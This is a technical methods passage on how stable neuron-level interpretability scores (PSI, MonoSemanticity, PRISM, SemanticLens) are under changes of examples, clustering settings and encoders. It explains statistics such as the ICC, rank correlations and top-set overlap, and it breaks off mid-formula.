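# Testing whether neuron-level interpretability scores are stable: clustering settings, random seeds and encoders

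## How a neuron-level score is computed and where its choices enter

A neuron-level interpretability score expresses as a number how easily a person could say what one unit of a neural network responds to. In practice, most of these scores measure only whether the unit responds to one concept or to several unrelated ones. Researchers want such scores because a single layer can hold thousands of units, too many to inspect by eye. But the score depends on many settings, and many of these have nothing to do with the unit, such as which second model turns pictures into vectors, how many groups a clustering algorithm forms, and which random number starts it. If changing these settings changes the score a lot, the score is weak evidence about the network.

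### Units, polysemanticity and sparse autoencoders

A unit is any part of a network that produces one number, its activation, at each position of an input. In a language model, the positions are words or pieces of words, and the unit is usually a neuron. In a convolutional image network, the positions are cells of a coarse grid over the image, and the unit is a channel. Latents of sparse autoencoders, explained below, are also units.

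A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, while a polysemantic unit responds to several with no evident connection, such as cellphones and rulers (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, NeurIPS 2025). The usual explanation is superposition. When a network has more features to represent than units, it can give each feature its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap, so that any single unit takes part in many features. On this account, individual units are the wrong place to look for clean concepts, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls the network's native basis "fundamentally uninterpretable".

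A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second model meant to undo the overlap. Its first half turns a vector of activations into a vector of latents, often many times longer, and its second half rebuilds the original vector from the latents. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping most latents at zero, through either a penalty on activity or a hard cap on the number of active latents. Pach and colleagues mostly cap the active latents at 20 and vary the width from 1 to 64 times the original. CLIP, the image-and-text model they study, has 768 activations at its output, so an SAE trained there has up to 49,152 latents. If the method works, each latent should stand for one concept, and researchers use a neuron-level score to check whether it does.

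### Embeddings, clusters and the silhouette

To judge whether two inputs show the same thing, a program needs a measure of similarity, and it usually borrows one from a separate pretrained model, the encoder. (The first half of an SAE unfortunately bears the same name; from here on the word means the separate model.) The encoder turns an image or a text into a vector, its embedding, so that similar content ends up in similar directions. CLIP learned from images paired with captions and puts both in one space, which lets one compare a picture with a phrase. The standard comparison is cosine similarity,

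$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is one minus that.

K-means is the most common way to group embeddings. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, usually at random. It then assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned embeddings, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. K-means always returns k groups, even when the data have no natural clusters, and a different random start can produce different groups.

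The silhouette coefficient measures how well the embeddings cluster. An embedding's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the silhouette is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. The average over all embeddings is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

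The silhouette also depends on the choice of distance measure. For vectors of length one, cosine distances of 0.2 and 0.5 equal straight-line distances of about 0.63 and 1. If every distance in the example equals its mean, switching from cosine to straight-line distance lowers the silhouette from 0.6 to 0.37, even though the embeddings and clusters stay the same.

### The common pipeline

To score a channel of an image network with a single number, the analyst first runs a dataset through the network and records how strongly the channel responds at each position. The analyst keeps the strongest responses, or a sample from the upper end of the range, and crops the part of the image behind each one. These n crops are the activating examples. An encoder embeds them, and a clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into groups. The reasoning is that the examples of a polysemantic channel will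 fall into distinct groups, such as dogs and car fronts, while those of a monosemantic channel will show little separation. The analyst then names the groups using class labels, a list of phrases or a language model, or just measures how far apart they are. Since even structureless data produce some clustering and some agreement with labels, a careful analyst also compares the raw value with a null baseline, meaning the values that the same computation gives on data without the structure of interest.

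Few scores take all of these steps, but each step requires a choice. The table lists the choices beside the default settings of the Polysemanticity Index (PSI), which is the running example from here on. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposed PSI as a score for convolutional channels.

| Step | Free choices | PSI's default |
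|---|---|---|
| Choose data | Dataset, resolution, whether class labels exist | Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels |
| Collect activating examples | n; strongest only or a sample from an upper range; whole input or crop; how many examples one image may supply | The 50 strongest patches, each the size of the channel's receptive field |
| Embed | Encoder and its version; scaling of the vectors | CLIP ViT-B/32, 512 numbers per patch, scaled to length one |
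| Cluster | Algorithm, distance, k or a rule for finding it, dimension reduction, random start | K-means with cosine distance; k from 2 to 5, best silhouette wins |
| Name or compare clusters | Labels, list of phrases, text encoder, language model that writes descriptions | Class labels, and 1,602 prompts in CLIP's text encoder |
| Calibrate | Type of null baseline, number of random draws, conversion to a common scale | One baseline per component, 20 draws each, z-score and sigmoid |
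| Reduce to one number | Mean, maximum or product; which end of the scale means polysemantic | Product of three components; high means polysemantic |

Changing the choice in one row usually affects other rows. For example, raising n from 50 to 200 brings in weaker activations, which shifts the clusters, may change which k is selected, and gives every cluster a new average to match against phrases.

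### The Polysemanticity Index in full

Gupta and Kumar compute PSI for two late stages of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. These stages are layer3 and layer4, the second of which has 2,048 channels. For each channel, they find the 50 positions with the highest activation across the dataset (they call this number K; here it is n). Because they rank positions rather than images, and the definition sets no limit per image, neighbouring positions in one photograph can supply two nearly identical patches.

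The first component, S, is geometric. With $\bar{s}_k$ for the average silhouette after k-means with k clusters,

$$S=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{k\in\{2,\dots,5\}}\bar{s}_k\Big).$$

The selected k is also used to compute the other components. The silhouette is undefined for k = 1, so PSI cannot identify a channel as having one cluster. A channel with a single concept can be recognized only by low values elsewhere in the score. Gupta and Kumar specify cosine distance for the clustering but don't state the distance for the silhouette, so anyone re-implementing PSI has to guess it.

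Q measures how well the clusters agree with the class labels of the source images, by normalised mutual information:

$$Q=\frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)}.$$

Here y is the list of class labels and l is the list of cluster assignments. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a list is over its categories, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one list reveals about the other. Q runs from 0 for unrelated lists to 1 for lists that match exactly. Its raw value depends on how many classes are among the patches. If the 50 patches come from ten classes, with five patches each, and each of two clusters contains five whole classes, then I and H(l) are both ln 2 ≈ 0.69, H(y) is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and Q is 0.46. With only two classes and an equally clean split, Q would be 1.

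D, which stands for open-vocabulary distinctness, brings in language. Gupta and Kumar average the embeddings in each cluster into a prototype and compute its cosine similarity with 1,602 prompts: 200 class names and 67 generic concepts, each in six phrasings. For cluster j they take the gap between the best match, $s_{j,1}$, and the runner-up, $s_{j,2}$, and then average the gaps:

$$D=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(s_{j,1}-s_{j,2}\right).$$

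A wide gap suggests that the cluster has one obvious name. The "distinctness" formula doesn't compare clusters with each other, so two clusters that both match "dog" best can both have wide gaps. The six phrasings can also cause a problem because the formula, as written, ranks prompts rather than concepts. Two phrasings of "dog" can take the top two places, which makes the gap tiny even if the cluster is easy to name.

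S, Q and D live on different scales and exceed zero by chance, hence the calibration. For each component Gupta and Kumar generate 20 random draws from a null baseline and take their mean μ and standard deviation σ. For S the draws are random rotations of the embeddings (a doubtful choice, because a rotation leaves every distance as it was). For Q they are random shufflings of the cluster assignments. For D the paper mentions two options, prompts from an unrelated domain or shuffled text embeddings. The observed value then becomes a z-score, its distance from the null mean in standard deviations, and the sigmoid function squeezes that into the range from 0 to 1:

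$$\hat{S}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{S-\mu_S}{\sigma_S+\epsilon},$$

with ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Q and D go through the same conversion, and the index is the product:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}.$$

As an invented example, suppose S is 0.20 and the null draws average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then z is 2 and Ŝ is 0.88. If Q is three standard deviations above its null, Q̂ is 0.95, and if D is exactly at chance, D̂ is 0.50. PSI is then 0.42. A channel at chance on all three counts scores 0.125, which is therefore the practical zero of the scale.

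The product is a soft version of the logical AND that Gupta and Kumar describe. A channel still scores 0.5 if its evidence in S and Q is overwhelming but nobody could name its clusters. A channel with a moderate z of about 1.35 on all three components also scores 0.5. Gupta and Kumar advise looking at the calibrated components separately. This is especially important in a stability test, because a new prompt list affects only D, while a new image encoder affects all three components.

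### Three scores built differently

Pach and colleagues do without both the cut-off n and the clusters. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) uses every image in a large and varied set and weights it by the unit's response. They embed the images with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair. They rescale the unit's activations so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1, and weight each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations, $r_{ij}$. The score is the weighted mean

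$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}},$$

and a high value means monosemantic, the reverse of PSI. Take three images with activations 1, 0.8 and 0.1, where the two strong ones have a similarity of 0.9 and the other two pairs 0.1. The weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and MS is 0.738 / 0.98 = 0.75.

Implementing MS from the earlier preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), gives different scores because its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight. This changes the 0.75 in the example to 0.25. The difference is much larger for an SAE latent, which is inactive on nearly all images. If a latent is active on 50 of 50,000 images, only about one pair in a million has nonzero weight, so its score under the printed formula could not exceed one millionth. Yet the preprint reports scores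 up to 1.00. The NeurIPS version prints the division by total weight, and its table of highest scores for CLIP has the same entries as the preprint's, so the correction evidently changed only the formula, not the computation.

The normalisation also sets the score's baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies MS to satellite images, points out that a unit responding equally to every input scores the sample's mean pairwise similarity. The raw CLIP neurons in the preprint seem to fit this case, since their average MS is 0.0135 in every layer, with a spread of a few ten-thousandths. The baseline depends on the encoder, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports inflated MS from encoders whose vectors all point in similar directions.

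PRISM, a method for language models from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), adds a language model to the scoring pipeline. For each unit, it draws 1,000 text excerpts evenly spaced over the top one per cent of activations, so that they do not all come from the very strongest activations. The sentence encoder gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct embeds the excerpts, and k-means always sorts them into five clusters. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and writes a short description. The same sentence encoder embeds the five descriptions, and the score is the mean cosine similarity over their ten pairs.

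A low mean similarity indicates polysemanticity. The paper once uses "low polysemanticity score" for the opposite case, so it is safer to go by the similarity. The score compares only the descriptions, not the excerpts. The developers tried smaller language models and got poor or generic descriptions. Generic descriptions resemble one another, so a weaker language model would presumably make units look more monosemantic than they are.

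SemanticLens is a toolkit for auditing networks by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Its polysemanticity measure is the simplest of the four. They collect strongly activating images, typically 30 per unit, and crop away the parts that contributed little to the activation. A foundation model such as CLIP embeds the crops, and a clustering method splits them in two. They add up the embeddings within each cluster, which leaves two vectors, u and v. In the general definition the score is one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity of the cluster sums; with two clusters there is one pair, and it reduces to

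$$1-\cos(u,v).$$

The method also splits a monosemantic unit, but the two halves point in nearly the same direction, so the score stays near 0. If a unit has three concepts, at least one of the two clusters must mix concepts. Dreyer and colleagues also tried scoring units by how much more coherent the examples become after the split, but dropped this variant because it did worse in their user study.

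Scores computed in such different ways can't be assumed to rank units or SAEs alike, or be treated as interchangeable. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several established metrics for SAEs on image models, including MS, and found that they did not correlate with one another or with a score that tests whether a language model can predict activations from a description. Part of this disagreement is unsurprising, because some of the metrics measure sparsity or reconstruction quality and were never meant to measure monosemanticity.

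### What people do with the scores

One use of a neuron-level score is to rank units and pick some for closer study. Gupta and Kumar present PSI as a way to screen for candidates. They used it to pick ten high-PSI channels of layer4, then replaced the most activating patch of an image with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 relative to the channel's typical range, while patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated unit lowered it. This result covers only those ten channels, and a different n or text encoder might change which ten of the 2,048 score highest. Pach and colleagues similarly recommend MS for selecting latents to steer a model's output.

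Researchers also use scores to make claims about whole layers. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth because, in ResNet-50, the median PSI of layer4 exceeds the 75th percentile of layer3. PRISM's score shows no consistent trend across the layers of four language models. The two findings come from different networks, data and scores, so we can't yet tell whether the networks themselves differ or only how they were measured.

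For SAEs, the conclusion can depend on the last row of the table, the reduction to one number. Pach and colleagues report the highest MS in each SAE. For one common type of SAE on CLIP's last layer, it rises from 0.57 at the original width to 1.00 at 64 times that width, compared with 0.01 for the raw neurons. The average, given in the preprint's appendix, rises from 0.12 at the original width to 0.19 at four and eight times that width, then falls to 0.13 at 64 times. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that scores across all latents fall off in very wide SAEs. But a maximum over 49,152 latents has far more chances to be high than a maximum over 768. A latent that fires on only two images also receives the similarity of that single pair as its score, so two near-duplicate photographs may be enough for a perfect score.

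## Deciding what has to stay stable and how to measure it

A neuron-level score can support four different claims, and a change of settings can invalidate one without affecting the others. With PSI, for example, "channel 1680 scores 0.6" is a claim about a value, and "channel 1680 is more polysemantic than channel 1721" is a claim about the ranking of units. Picking the ten channels with the highest PSI for closer study relies on a claim about a selected set, that those ten belong at the top. The claim "layer4 is more polysemantic than layer3" compares two groups.

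To test any of these claims, the analyst scores the units under two or more specifications. A specification is one complete set of choices, from the dataset to the final formula. The analyst then chooses a statistic that fits the claim.

### Values

The simplest statistic for values is the mean absolute difference. For N units with scores $x_{i1}$ and $x_{i2}$ under two specifications, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x_{i1}-x_{i2}\right|.$$

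It is on the same scale as the score, but it doesn't tell us whether a difference of 0.05 is small compared with the differences between units. The intraclass correlation (ICC) does. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each measurement as a sum:

$$x_{ij}=\mu+r_i+c_j+v_{ij}.$$

Applied to a stability test, μ is the overall mean and $r_i$ is how far unit i truly lies from it. The term $c_j$ is a shift that specification j gives to every unit, and $v_{ij}$ is noise. Writing σ² for the variance of each term, there are two versions of the ICC:

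$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2},\qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2}.$$

The agreement version treats a shift as an error, while the consistency version ignores it. To estimate the variances, put the scores in a grid with N rows for the units and m columns for the specifications. Let $M_U$ be m times the variance of the row means and $M_S$ be N times the variance of the column means. Let $M_E$ be the sum of squares that remains after removing row and column means, divided by (N − 1)(m − 1). Then

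$$\sigma_r^2\approx\frac{M_U-M_E}{m},\qquad \sigma_c^2\approx\frac{M_S-M_E}{N},\qquad \sigma_v^2\approx M_E.$$

The table below applies these statistics to five invented units. Specification B adds 0.20 to every score from specification A. Specification C swaps A's scores between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, so the average stays the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
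| Unit 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Unit 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Unit 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Unit 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute difference from A | – | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Agreement ICC with A | – | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Consistency ICC with A | – | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman correlation with A | – | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Top two shared with A | – | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

For A and B, the row means run from 0.30 to 0.70, so $M_U$ is 0.05. The column means are 0.40 and 0.60, so $M_S$ is 0.10, and nothing remains for $M_E$. This gives σ_r² = 0.025 and σ_c² = 0.02, and an agreement ICC of 0.025 / 0.045 = 0.56. (For C, the estimate of σ_c² is slightly negative, and the table counts it as zero.)

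B ranks the units in the same order as A, but every value is different. If an analyst calls units above 0.45 polysemantic, there are two such units under A and four under B. C's values are closer to A's, but C changes which units are in the top two. So neither B nor C is more stable overall.

Medical researchers have had the same problem with questionnaires. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of instruments for cancer patients under palliative care, calls the Pearson and Spearman correlations inadequate for measuring test-retest reliability because they ignore systematic error. Of 29 studies with continuous scores, 18 relied on a correlation anyway, and none of those that used the ICC stated which version. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when there is a shift. If the shift is the same for every unit, the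 analyst can subtract it, and the consistency ICC estimates how reliable the corrected scores would be. An older one-way formula, which assumes there is no shift, gives 0.43 for A and B and estimates neither quantity.

The ICC also depends on how much the tested units differ. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an ICC of 0.80 if the units' true levels have a standard deviation of 0.10, but only 0.26 if theirs is 0.03. A layer of very similar units can therefore have a poor ICC even if no score changes much. A high ICC also doesn't mean that values repeat exactly. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had models mark 291 grading criteria five times each. The steadiest model had an ICC of 0.874, but its exact repeatability was only 49.8%. It is best to report the mean absolute difference alongside the ICC.

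### Rankings

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank. If $d_i$ is the difference between unit i's two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation works with pairs of units. Each pair counts +1 if both specifications put it in the same order and −1 if they don't, and τ is the average:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(x_{i1}-x_{j1})\,\operatorname{sign}(x_{i2}-x_{j2}).$$

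In the example, A and C order two of the ten pairs differently, so τ is 0.6. Kendall's version is easier to interpret, because the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ) / 2, here 80%. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses Kendall's τ to test whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering a model, with 30 SAEs in each of three settings. When many units have the same score, for example because they never activate, a variant called τ_b corrects for the ties. Spearman's version suits an analyst who plans to average a unit's rank over several specifications. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho to Measure the Stability* that it is the natural measure of stability in that case.

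It is hard to tell from a correlation alone whether a ranking is good enough to use. Gupta and Kumar report a Spearman correlation of 0.42 between PSI rankings from 40 and from 50 patches, and 0.21 between those from 10 and from 50. For the component D, the correlation between rankings before and after a change of text encoder is also 0.21. The number of top-scoring units that two specifications share is a more concrete measure.

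The conversion assumes that the two sets of scores are jointly normal, or would be after some rescaling that keeps their order. First turn Spearman's ρ into the ordinary correlation r of the normal variables:

$$r=2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

This converts 0.21 to 0.220 and 0.42 to 0.436. The bivariate normal distribution then gives the probability that a unit in the top tenth under one specification is also in the top tenth under the other, $P(Z_2>1.28\mid Z_1>1.28)$.

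| Spearman correlation | Share of the top tenth in common |
|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 10% |
| 0.21 | 18% |
| 0.42 | 29% |
| 0.70 | 48% |
| 0.80 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 70% |

The top tenth of layer4's 2,048 channels is about 205 channels. Two specifications with a correlation of 0.42 would share about 59 of these, compared with about 20 by chance. Of the top ten channels, they would share fewer than one on average. The true overlap could be higher if the specifications agree better about extreme units than about ordinary ones, so it is worth counting directly.

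A confidence interval for the correlation between encoders is more useful than a significance test. Gupta and Kumar call the text-encoder correlation of 0.21 "modest but statistically significant", and with 200 channels its p-value is about 0.003. But the test only rules out zero correlation, which hardly anyone would have expected. With 2,048 channels, a correlation of 0.05 would also be significant, although the two encoders would share only about 12% of their top tenth of channels. For a correlation of 0.21 with 200 channels, the confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.34, and even at the upper end, three quarters of the top tenth would not be shared.

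### Sets selected from the top

Statisticians have studied the stability of selected sets mostly in the context of choosing input variables for predictive models. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) note that there are many measures of this stability but no agreed one. One measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set has t units and they share r, the index is r / (2t − r).

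Any such number should be compared with chance, since two random halves of a layer share half their members on average. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) divide the observed Jaccard index by t / (2N − t), its approximate value for two random sets of t items drawn from N, and call the ratio lift. They apply lift to autointerpretability scores. To produce these scores, one language model describes an SAE latent and another tests how well the description predicts the latent's activity.

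Lift is 1 at chance, but its maximum depends on the number of units. Two identical top tens have a lift of 49 if there are 250 units and 409 if there are 2,048. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists fixed bounds among the properties that a stability measure should have, along with an expected value of 0 for random selection. The consistency index fits this better:

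$$I=\frac{rN-t^2}{t(N-t)}=\frac{r/t-t/N}{1-t/N}.$$

It is 0 on average for random sets and 1 for identical ones. If two top tenths share 29% of their units, the second form gives I = (0.29 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.21.

We can test the stability of a top list by selecting it again under each specification and averaging the index over all pairs of lists. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) averages the index this way for models of patient data, but it produces the lists by resampling the patients.

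### Differences between groups

For two layers or two SAEs, the question is whether the difference keeps its sign and roughly its size. The units of one group have no counterparts in the other, so the ICC and the rank correlation can't compare the groups. Instead, the analyst computes the difference in means under every specification, along with Cohen's d, which divides it by the pooled standard deviation of the units:

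$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

By the usual convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two SAE designs, Matryoshka and standard, on a small language model. They found d = −0.44 for a score based on a language model's token-by-token predictions of activations, −0.10 for a second score and 0.01 for a third. The direction and size of the difference depended on the score, even with the data and all other settings fixed.

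The raw difference should appear next to d because noise shrinks d. Suppose two layers' mean scores differ by 0.05 and the scores within each layer have a standard deviation of 0.10, so that d is 0.5. A specification that adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 raises the overall standard deviation to 0.14 and lowers d to 0.35, although the means still differ by 0.05.

An equal shift in both groups' scores cancels out, but an unequal shift can create or remove a difference. For example, PSI's patches are smaller in layer3 than in layer4, so an encoder that represents small, blurry crops poorly might change layer3's scores more. Gupta and Kumar report a p-value far below one in a million for the difference between the two layers. This shows that the score distributions differ under PSI's default settings, but a different encoder could still shrink or reverse the gap.

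### Why averages look stable

Noise that is independent from unit to unit largely cancels in an average. If each unit's score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of 1,000 units has noise of only

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 0.0016.$$

Suppose the units' true levels also have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then the ICC is 0.5, and two runs share about 32% of the units in their top tenth. The mean would look almost perfectly stable even though about two thirds of the selected units changed.

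This matters for the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which averages the similarity of sampled pairs of images that activate a latent. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* introduces the score and repeats the sampling ten times, with up to 1,000 pairs per latent. It reports a standard deviation "on the order of" 0.00001 (its table gives 0.00006) and calls this sufficiently stable. But that is the standard deviation of the mean score over all 3,058 active latents in the SAE.

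If the noise is independent, the typical noise per latent is 0.00006 × √3,058, or about 0.0034. That is 4% of the mean score of 0.084, so the sampling is probably harmless for most uses. With only 50 pairs, the same calculation gives 0.010, or 12% of the mean. Some latents have no sampling noise because the method uses all their pairs, as it does for a latent active on 45 images, which has 990 pairs. The other latents must therefore be noisier than the typical figure. The stability of the ranking depends on how widely the latents' true scores spread, and the paper doesn't report rank correlations or overlaps between the ten runs.

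Van der Ben and colleagues found a much worse case when they scored the same latents on four text collections. On the small model, the mean of their steadiest score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but its ICC was only 0.151. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But for one of the other scores, the top ten latents on two similar collections of web text overlapped less than expected by chance (lift 0.68).

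### Intervals for units and for examples

Every statistic above is an estimate from a limited number of units and examples, so it needs an interval. A simple way to get one is to bootstrap over units, which means drawing N units at random with replacement, keeping each unit's scores from all specifications together, and recomputing the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It shows how much the statistic might change with other units from the same layer. It will be too narrow if many units are near-copies of one another, because there are then fewer than N independent units.

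A bootstrap over examples shows how much a single unit's score depends on which images or texts happened to be in the dataset. The quick version resamples the 50 patches of a PSI channel, but about 18 of the 50 draws will be repeats. Identical patches have a distance of zero, so the repeats make the clusters look tighter and raise the silhouette. This version also misses the dataset's effect on which patches reach the top 50. A better test leaves out a random half of the images, finds the top patches again and repeats the whole computation, though the top activations will be weaker with half the data. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) describes the ideal test, drawing several new datasets from the same population.

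Intervals can change how one reads a result. Van der Ben and colleagues report an ICC of 0.295 for one score after changing the language model that writes the descriptions. The interval runs from −0.133 to 0.647, so the reliability could be anything from nil to moderate. Another score has an ICC of −0.021 across repeated draws of examples, which is better read as no measurable reliability than as less consistent than chance, as they describe it. Its interval includes zero, and Liljequist and colleagues explain that the true ICC in this model can't be negative.

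### Choosing the threshold

Common labels call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Liljequist and colleagues show what such labels allow. With no shift,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_v/\sigma_r)^2},$$

so an ICC of 0.8 permits noise half as large as the true spread between units. If the noise must stay below a tenth of the spread, the ICC has to be about 0.99. Which of these is acceptable depends on what the analyst will do with the score.

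An analyst who uses a fixed cutoff should count how many units cross it when the specification changes. An overlap of 50% may be enough for a list of candidates that a person will inspect anyway, because a wrong candidate wastes only some time, but it would not be enough for a study that draws general conclusions from ten selected channels. For a claim about layers, the ranking within each layer can be unstable as long as the difference between layers holds under every reasonable specification.

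The threshold has to be fixed before the results are in, because the same result can pass one published threshold and fail another. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2. Kuncheva, who proposed the consistency index, regards a value above 0.5 as high stability, according to *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021). The PSI correlation of 0.42, with an estimated 29% overlap in the top tenth, has a lift of about 3.2, well above 2, but a consistency index of only 0.21. A consistency index of 0.5 would require an overlap of 55% and a Spearman correlation between 0.75 and 0.8.

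The lift threshold is especially lenient for short lists. Two top-ten lists drawn from 250 latents have a lift of 2.6 if they share just one latent. Anyone who picks the statistic after seeing the results can call the same ranking stable or unstable. A sound plan states the claim, the specifications, the statistic and the threshold before the first comparison.

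## Varying the activating examples and the clustering settings

To find out how far a score depends on its examples and its clustering, the analyst computes it for a set of units under the default specification, changes one setting, and computes it again for the same units. Everything else stays fixed, including the seed. For PSI, these changes would cover the main choices:

| Setting | PSI's default | Changes to try |
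|---|---|---|
| Number of examples, n | 50 | 10, 25, 100, 200 |
| Sampling rule | The strongest positions in the dataset | At most one patch per image; a sample of everything above 75% of the maximum; a sample over the whole range |
| Number of clusters, k | Best silhouette from 2 to 5 | Fixed at 2, 3, 4 or 5; best silhouette from 2 to 10 |
| Algorithm | K-means | Hierarchical, density-based, mixture model |
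| Distance | Cosine | Straight-line |
| Dimension reduction | None | The first 5, 10 or 20 principal components |

Of these settings, Gupta and Kumar varied only n.

Each run should save the partition (which example went into which cluster) as well as the score, because two equally good partitions can lead to different accounts of a unit. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes four groups of points that can reasonably be split into two clusters by either a horizontal or a vertical cut. If the groups are black dogs, white dogs, black cats and white cats, one cut suggests a unit for dogs and cats and the other a unit for dark and light fur, though both cuts could have the same silhouette score.

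Changing one setting can change another. For example, a new n can change the selected k. Running the series twice, once letting k vary and once holding each unit's k at its default value, separates the direct effect of n from the effect of the change in k.

For vectors of length one, switching between straight-line and cosine distance usually changes the clusters little, because the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance and both put pairs of examples in the same order. The shift in silhouettes described earlier matters more when scores are compared with a fixed cutoff than when they are ranked.

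Fifty examples span at most 49 dimensions around their mean, so keeping 49 principal components preserves every straight-line distance between them. But principal component analysis first subtracts the mean, which changes the cosine similarities. One way to keep dimension reduction from affecting the score is to use it only for plotting, as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do in *NeuronScope*, a system that writes several descriptions for each neuron of a language model.

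### PSI's rankings at different values of n

PSI rankings from fewer patches agree only weakly with the ranking from 50. Gupta and Kumar report correlations of 0.21 at n = 10, 0.41 at n = 30 and 0.42 at n = 40. In their main text they call the rankings "robust to reasonable variations in key hyperparameters", but in the figure caption they write that the rankings "remain sensitive to this hyperparameter", which fits these correlations better.

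They also point to the rise of the correlation towards the baseline. But it has to rise, because the samples are nested: the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50 strongest. To see how much correlation the shared patches produce by themselves, suppose that a score were a plain average of independent values with variance σ², and that the units didn't differ at all. Let A be the average of m values and B the average of n values that include those m. Each shared value has weight 1/m in A and 1/n in B, so the covariance is σ²/n, and

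$$\operatorname{corr}(A,B)=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\left(\sigma/\sqrt{m}\right)\left(\sigma/\sqrt{n}\right)}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

The third column below converts this to a Spearman correlation, assuming normal scores.

| Patches | Shared examples alone | As a Spearman correlation | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

Real differences between units would raise the correlation above this benchmark, but PSI's correlation is only about half the benchmark at all three sizes. An average's correlation would also fall to half the benchmark if each run added new noise with as much variance as the average itself. This suggests that the examples are not the only source of noise.

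However, PSI isn't an average, and the instability has other possible explanations. The ten strongest patches may differ in kind from the next forty, and a few extra patches can move the selected k from 2 to 3, which changes all three components at once. Random clustering starts and PSI's calibration are also possible causes. A direct check is to compute PSI twice with the same 50 patches and different seeds. If those two rankings also correlate at only about 0.5, most of the instability is unrelated to n.

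Disjoint samples make a better test of the examples. If the units' true levels have variance τ², two averages over separate sets of n examples correlate at

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n},$$

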